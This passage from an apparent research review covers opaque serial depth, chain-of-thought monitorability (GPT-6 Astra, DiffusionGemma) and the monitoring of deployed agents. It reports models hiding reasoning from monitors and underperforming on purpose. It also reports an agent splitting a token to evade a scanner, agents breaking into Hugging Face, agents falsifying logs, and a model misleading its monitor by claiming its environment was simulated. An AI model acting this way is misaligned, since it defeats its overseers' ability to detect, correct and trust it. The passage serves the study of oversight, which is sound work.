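3. Count 1 for an operation on one or two numbers. For a sum of n numbers, count log₂ n, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs at the same time.
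4. At each operation, add its own depth to the largest depth among the operations that feed it.
5. Repeat this for every readable point and take the largest total.

The small example network has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Neurons in the hidden layers then replace any negative result with zero.

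| Layer | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening the hidden layers adds a lot of parallel work but very little depth. With 4,000 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would have a depth of 12 instead of 2, and the total would be 29, while the number of weights would rise from 24 to about 16 million.

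For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the bounds by hand, counting every token as readable. With T tokens of text, they are

- 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for the model with 1 billion parameters, or 4,490 at its maximum length
- 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for the model with 27 billion, or 11,662 at its maximum length.

Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 8 or 20. An automatic calculator released with the paper takes seconds instead of the hours needed by hand, but its bounds for these models are 27% to 29% higher.

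These numbers are upper limits on how long a chain of dependent steps a model can complete between two written tokens. The limit for Gemma 3 27B is 11,662, but this isn't a count of reasoning steps, because most of that depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. A shallower circuit might also compute the same function, and training may have left much of the available depth unused. The bound can therefore rule out silent computations that need a longer chain, but it can't show whether the model silently did one that needs a shorter chain.

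Comparing bounds across designs can also mislead. The calculator gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design with 28 layers and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues inferred that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But when Engels and colleagues ran it on Gemma 4, the bound was higher for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters (21,235) than for the dense one with 31 billion (13,750). Either the pattern doesn't hold in general or the bound is much looser for some designs than for others.

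### How depth grows in other designs

These discrepancies are much smaller than the differences between kinds of network. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the activation vectors, T the number of tokens and R the number of reasoning steps before the answer. The formulas omit constant factors.

| Design | Growth of the bound on opaque depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in written tokens | L (log T + log D) |
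| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that reasons in continuous vectors | L R (log T + log D) |
| Model with a memory that people can't read | no bound in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes a vector from each token to the next within the same layer, so the chain of computation grows with the text. A model that reasons in continuous vectors skips the sampler and feeds its last activation back into the first layer. After 1,000 such steps, its opaque depth is 1,000 times that of one forward pass. An unreadable memory can accumulate work from any number of earlier runs, so the last row has no bound.

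The recurrent formula also gives only an upper bound on depth. Mamba, a recurrent design, usually runs one token at a time, but a mathematically equivalent parallel method exists. Because depth is defined by the shallowest circuit, Mamba's depth is only moderately greater than a comparable transformer's.

### DiffusionGemma

The formulas don't specify which points a person can read, and in Google's DiffusionGemma the choice of those points changes the result by a factor of about 26. DiffusionGemma fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 steps, rather than writing from left to right. Each step passes the current tokens and one vector per position to the next. The vector is an average of token vectors, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is 0.6 times the vector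 for "cat" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dog".

Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways. If nobody can read what passes between steps, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read it, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The larger figure assumes all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce it to about a third.)

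The researchers restricted the vectors to find out which figure was more appropriate. At each position, they kept the probabilities of tokens above 3% and gave all the others the same small value. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so its performance didn't depend on the information they had removed. The researchers then looked at the surviving tokens in replies to 800 real user prompts. Even in the first step, more than 85% matched, or were similar in meaning to, a token that ended up at that position or within ten positions of it.

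This is good evidence that the lower figure better describes the current DiffusionGemma. It doesn't cover the remaining tokens, which make up as much as 15% of the total in the early steps. Engels and colleagues also warn that the result depends on how this model builds its vectors, and that heavy training on outcomes could make a later model's vectors much harder to read.

DiffusionGemma's finished text can still mislead a reader about how the model produced it. When asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning, the model first put 9 at the front of the canvas. It then worked out the reasoning further along and changed the 9 to the correct answer, 8. In another task, it had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms and only then replaced it. The 3 was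 necessary for the calculation but is missing from the final reply, so an overseer would need to see the intermediate canvases.

### Deciding readability before training

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, wanted a rule that developers could apply before they train a model. Working at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, they define a readable point by its origins. It has to meet three conditions:

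- The model first learned to imitate human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
- The point can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

Training also must not pass gradients back through the point, because the gradients could adjust the tokens to suit the next layer instead of a human reader. A natural language autoencoder fails the third condition, even if its descriptions are fluent, because it is trained to produce text from which another model can reconstruct activations.

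For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, they estimate a depth of about

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. LLaMA 3-70B at 2,048 tokens comes to 80 × (52 + 11 + 17), or 6,400. If the same network spent 2,000 steps reasoning in vectors, the figure would be around 12.8 million. (Redwood's gates can compute any function of two numbers, so these figures are not comparable with the bounds for Gemma.)

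Doubling the width of LLaMA 3-70B would add 320 to its depth, or 5%, which helps explain why depth has grown slowly in open models over recent years. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth mostly rises with the number of layers, with two recent exceptions, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kimi-K3 uses layers that carry information from token to token, and they consider its extra depth a real but moderate concern. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their definition, which gives full weight to long chains of very small calculations.

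By design, the measure does not account for changes to the text after the first stage of training. A model's depth stays the same if reinforcement learning turns its reasoning into gibberish, or if a developer trains it to do several written steps in one forward pass. Models that revise a whole page of tokens at once, without extra vectors, count as shallow, although Sheffield and colleagues expect these models' reasoning to be harder to follow.

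DiffusionGemma counts as deep under this definition because its vectors never had to resemble anything people write. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that interpretability tools can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect such tools to work less well on larger models. The experiment by Engels and colleagues is better evidence about the model Google released than a rule about where its vectors came from. But a developer deciding whether to train a much larger model of the same kind has no such experiment to consult, so the stricter rule is more useful in that case.

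### The reported design of GPT-6 Astra

This question became a public dispute in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used *recurrent depth* in its new model, GPT-6 Astra (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*). A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. Looping need not make a model unusually deep, since two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120, but a developer can easily add more passes. In one variant, the passes share a key-value cache, so depth grows with every token.

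Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. In a statement that Sheffield and colleagues quote, he said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't calculate the depth of the newer models from this. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

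Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, pointed out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary extra layers would, but doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and called for an industry-wide technical standard.

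### When the text is a true record

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A model's limited depth restricts what it can compute without writing, but this doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the model may still leave out a reason for its answer or use words in a way that readers misunderstand. When a task is easy enough for one forward pass, the model can reach its answer without relying on the text, and the written reasoning may be only a plausible justification. Turpin and colleagues documented unfaithful reasoning in 2023.

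The written reasoning is much more informative when the model can't do the task without it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two studies from 2025, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by Deng and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR, that used tasks on which models did well only with a chain of thought. The researchers searched for prompts that would let a model evade a monitor and still succeed at the task, but the models struggled to do both. A model may therefore give a false account of its motives while still writing down the intermediate results it needs.

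These results describe particular models and could change with training. In theory, a transformer can hide a computation in ordinary-looking text so well that no efficient reader could detect it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model specifically to do so would eventually work. Developers could also make the written reasoning more misleading by accident, because a model penalised for suspicious thoughts may stop writing them down without changing what it does.

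### Testing monitorability

Nobody can check every sentence of a chain of thought against the activations behind it. Researchers therefore test something narrower, *monitorability*, which is whether a monitor can use the text to predict a fact that the testers already know. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of such tests in 2025. They are of three types:

- *Intervention.* The testers change something in the prompt that alters the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to recognise the effect in the reasoning. Oldfield and colleagues' test with hints about forum anecdotes worked on a similar principle.
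- *Process.* The model solves a problem that has only a few possible routes, such as one that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence of one of them.
- *Outcome property.* The testers know something about the result. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes the tests, for example, the model must have cheated, and the monitor looks for signs of this in the reasoning.

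The usual score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. A monitor can score below 1 even when the text is completely honest, because the fact in question may not appear in it.

Engels and colleagues report that monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better on these tests than monitors that couldn't, and that longer chains were generally easier to monitor. They ran the open tests on DiffusionGemma and found it about as monitorable as Gemma 4, although its chains of thought were shorter. This may be partly because its answers filled many canvases, which it completes one after another like an ordinary model. The tests provided little evidence about hidden misconduct, since DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on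 the one open test designed to expose it.

### The fall in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. The table gives four of the measurements. The first comes from a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, and AISI made the second and third. The time horizon is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model solves half the time.

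| Measurement | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Controls its reasoning as instructed, in chains of 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| Controls its reasoning as instructed, AISI's test | 93% | 48% |
| Time horizon on maths without written reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor detects from the reasoning, when the model has instructions to hide them | under 11% | nearly 100% |

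The third row is relevant to the argument from depth. If Pachocki's statement is right, Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, yet the problems it solves without written reasoning are more than eight times as long as Sol's. Depth may have risen somewhat from Sol to Astra, but a model can also learn to do far more with the depth it has. A bound on depth therefore can't establish how much silent reasoning a particular model can do.

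The 30.9-minute figure is uncertain. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A separate paper, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, could not locate Astra's limit because Astra solved too many of the tasks. As an illustration, the paper calculates that if three sets of much longer tasks were added and Astra failed them all, the estimate would be an hour, with an interval from 11 minutes to 5.9 hours.

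OpenAI also compared monitors that read only the reasoning with monitors that read the actions too. In one test, it told Astra to attack a decoy system. The monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack at first, but substantially fewer once Astra knew about the monitor, even without instructions to evade it. A monitor that saw the full record, including actions, caught every attack in all conditions. In some other sabotage tests, Astra occasionally got past a monitor of this kind. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that Astra's monitorability from the full record was also significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

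Watching actions helps least against deliberate underperformance, which could make a dangerous model look safe in a test. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told them to. A deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so by Ferrando's proposition a monitor can tell them apart only if the reasoning shows that the error was deliberate. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of these answers from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra.

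Astra did much worse at hiding long reasoning. OpenAI gave it maths problems that took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. Astra solved them, but a monitor with the full record detected the extra work every time. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this inference, arguing that useful notes need not be incriminating. For example, someone plotting a revolution can write down train times without revealing the plot, even if the police read the notebook. The maths test was also easier for the monitor than a real case would be, because the monitor was looking for irrelevant maths and any of it was a sign of the secret task.

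Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI asked Astra to misbehave, so they show what the model can do, not how often it misbehaves unprompted. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. This is encouraging, but the flags count only what a monitor detects, and OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought. When asked, Astra could also make its reasoning less revealing on a monitorability test, so a good score on such a test is weaker evidence than it was for earlier models.

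Overseers outside the company have less information. AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. The interface for ordinary users shows only summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in AISI's long simulated cyberattacks. AISI ran no tests with agents and makes no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall.

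The cause of the decline is disputed. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI attributes it to a jump in intelligence rather than to the new architecture or to direct training pressure on the chain of thought. According to the LessWrong commentary, the drop is too large for that explanation alone and is concentrated in tests where a model would have something to hide. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with a significant contribution from greater depth. OpenAI has not released the architectural details that could help settle this. Developers can reverse the change in their next model if architecture or training is responsible. But if Korbak is right, each more capable model will tend to be harder to monitor, and the ability to rely on this method is already "progressively diminishing", as Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) three days after Astra's release.

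## What deployed systems show about monitoring

Laboratory tests measure how well a monitor judges the runs it receives. In practice, monitoring also depends heavily on which runs reach the monitor, how soon they do, and how people respond to its alarms. OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of this in the summer of 2026, after agents at both companies had broken into other organisations' systems. Most of the evidence is self-reported.

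### What developers monitor

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work alone for days. When earlier models met a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, a scanner blocked an attempt to use a login token, so the model split the token into pieces that the scanner didn't recognise. A check that looks at each action separately can easily miss a plan like this. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that examines the whole run so far. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

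Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier the company uses to monitor for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it acts before any harm is done by blocking the tool call, ending the task and alerting a person.

| Monitor | What it covers | When it works | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
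| OpenAI's whole-run monitor | Limited internal use of a long-running model | Live | The session pauses and the user decides |
| OpenAI's expanded chain-of-thought monitoring | Training and evaluation of frontier models, internal coding agents | Alerts within 30 minutes, as a goal | Staff can stop the run |
| Anthropic's escape classifier | Internal cybersecurity evaluations and, in a modified form, higher-risk training | Live | The action is blocked and the task ends |
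| Anthropic's offline monitoring | Most other internal use of frontier agents | Afterwards | Too late to block the action |
| Anthropic's classifiers for released models | Customers' inputs and the model's outputs | Live | Prohibited cyber activity is blocked |

These descriptions give no catch rates, false-alarm rates or computing costs. OpenAI says only that it deliberately made the first version of its whole-run monitor conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms do occur.

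OpenAI tested its new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI calls this a replay but acknowledges that the model may not attempt the same action twice, so the test can't show whether the safeguards would have stopped the original runs.

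### From alarm to response

When a monitor alerts a person, the agent can continue until somebody stops it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

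Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent may run for an hour before anyone intervenes. At 19 milliseconds per token, it could write about 190,000 tokens in that time, or fewer if it spent part of the hour waiting for tools. An hour's delay is acceptable for stopping a campaign that lasts several days, but not for preventing the deletion of a database. Anthropic's classifier can block a single action before it happens, but the agent has to wait for the classifier's decision, and Anthropic doesn't say how long that takes.

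Extending monitoring to more workloads can also delay a developer's other work. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tested its defences and expanded its monitoring. Measuring the overhead of monitoring as a percentage of computing time per run would leave out this delay.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

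Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was internally testing how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

The table shows the main warnings and responses that OpenAI reports.

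| Date in 2026 | What came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A security tool detected unusual network activity, which responders traced to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the known flaws and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
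| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise that its agents were probably responsible. The alert that led to the discovery was about later activity inside OpenAI's own network, and Hugging Face had already detected and announced the intrusion.

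The evidence suggests that, while the agents were running, oversight was limited mainly by how much of their reasoning was read rather than how much was recorded. OpenAI had saved the reasoning, but its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding work, not on research runs like these. The alerts in June and July came from conventional monitoring of networks, services and accounts. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the saved reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during training.

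People had read several of the warnings. In June, two weeks before the break-in, responders correctly identified both the evaluation and the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents weren't aware of the message board or its significance in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

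OpenAI also claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight about a known case and doesn't report how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged. An alert a day before the breach wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the June alert came two weeks before it and didn't prevent it. The new instruction to pause a run unless the alarm is demonstrably false may matter more than the better monitor, because it would probably have required the staff on call in June to stop the run.

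### Reconstructing what happened

Nobody read the records in time, so outside investigators had to read them later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack.

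At 30 seconds per item, one person would need about 580 hours to read the messages and files. Three people working eight hours a day for six days work a total of 144 hours. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all.

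They therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to run 1.3 billion tokens through the model in just over three minutes. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free. OpenAI hasn't published the cost of the original runs, so outsiders can't calculate the investigation's cost as a share of it.

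The human investigators then had to judge the analysis agents' reports, which ran to well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, they would take more than 33 hours to read. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

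The recording had gaps too:

- *Times.* The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.
- *Missing activity.* They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action behind each one in the transcripts. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board.
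- *False entries.* About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious, but more skilful falsification might have escaped them.

The false entries are the most serious of these problems because an audit depends on accurate records. To protect the records, an overseer can log each command as it runs, using a separate machine that the agent can't reach. A replay could have tested some of the doubtful entries, but OpenAI had cut off access to the main model after the incident. The investigators couldn't query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

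### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's experience also suggests that storing transcripts is far easier than reviewing them. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but in most cases it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. US Representative Casar's office noted in a letter that the earliest incident then known, from April 2026, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

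Anthropic's initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from evaluations with internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and one more incident, which had happened in January, was recorded in them. Anthropic had therefore held the record for about seven months before finding it.

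Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. As in Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the second stage can't find anything the first discards. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the larger search, so finding them again is weak evidence of how many unknown incidents the search would catch.

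The four incidents consisted of seven runs. A monitor that caught all seven but falsely flagged one in 10,000 of the other transcripts would raise about 48,000 false alarms, or nearly 7,000 for every real case. At five minutes each, people would need about 4,000 hours to check them. The missing false-alarm rates are therefore a serious omission, because a monitor that looks very accurate in a test could still raise more alarms than its reviewers can check.

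Reviewers also make mistakes when they do check flags. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Even an accurate monitor doesn't help if it isn't turned on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers didn't cover contractors' chats until eleven months later, in April 2026.

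### Reasoning that misleads a monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the cybersecurity classifiers for one of its released models would have blocked all three. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in Claude Code, its coding product, would have blocked two.

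New offline monitors that read the chain of thought also caught two incidents but missed the one that worried Anthropic most. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. The monitor treated this claim as true and concluded that nobody was at risk.

The run's tool results were better evidence than the model's own account. Anthropic showed each result, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. A monitor that examined the tool results before reading the model's interpretation might therefore have reached a different verdict, but it would also need to recognise actual simulations.

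This complicates Baker and colleagues' finding in favour of reading the chain of thought, because reasoning can persuade its reader as well as reveal an intention. Anthropic's investigators made a similar mistake when their initial report relied on what Claude said about its beliefs, and they now say they should not have made such strong claims. They have since used natural language autoencoders and another tool to read Claude's activations, and the results weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state.

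While reviewing its training systems in the spring, Anthropic found that a fraction of runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. A monitor trained or tested before the model changed in this way could become less reliable, even if the monitor itself has no flaw.

### When the server runs the wrong computation

A monitor for misconduct won't necessarily detect that a server is running a model incorrectly. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults in its serving systems. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. After Anthropic changed how it distributed load, the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic's usual evaluations didn't reveal the problem, partly because the model often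 recovers from isolated mistakes.

With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, a random sample of 1,000 would have included about eight of them. Whether an auditor could recognise them from the text would depend on how much the two kinds of server differed. Checking a log of which server handled each request would have been much simpler.

Customers face a similar problem when several companies serve the same open model. In 2025, Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, compared providers of that model and found that some returned invalid tool calls more often than others. The providers were nominally offering the same weights, so customers couldn't judge from the model's name how well an agent would work. A comparison like this can't establish why the results differ. The cause may be rounded weights, a fault in the software that formats tool calls, or different settings.

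Karvonen and colleagues examined the computation more directly by spot-checking companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, comparing their replies against a trusted copy of the model. A spot check covers only the replies that the checkers request, and a provider may change its software afterwards. Checkers also can't assume that a good result for a small open model holds for a closed model whose weights they don't have.

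These cases don't give a failure rate for deployed systems, because they leave out failures that nobody noticed. They probably also understate how long faults take to find, since the faults that take longest are the most likely to be still undiscovered. A developer could estimate how much its monitoring misses by planting known faults and staged misconduct in its traffic, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many they find.
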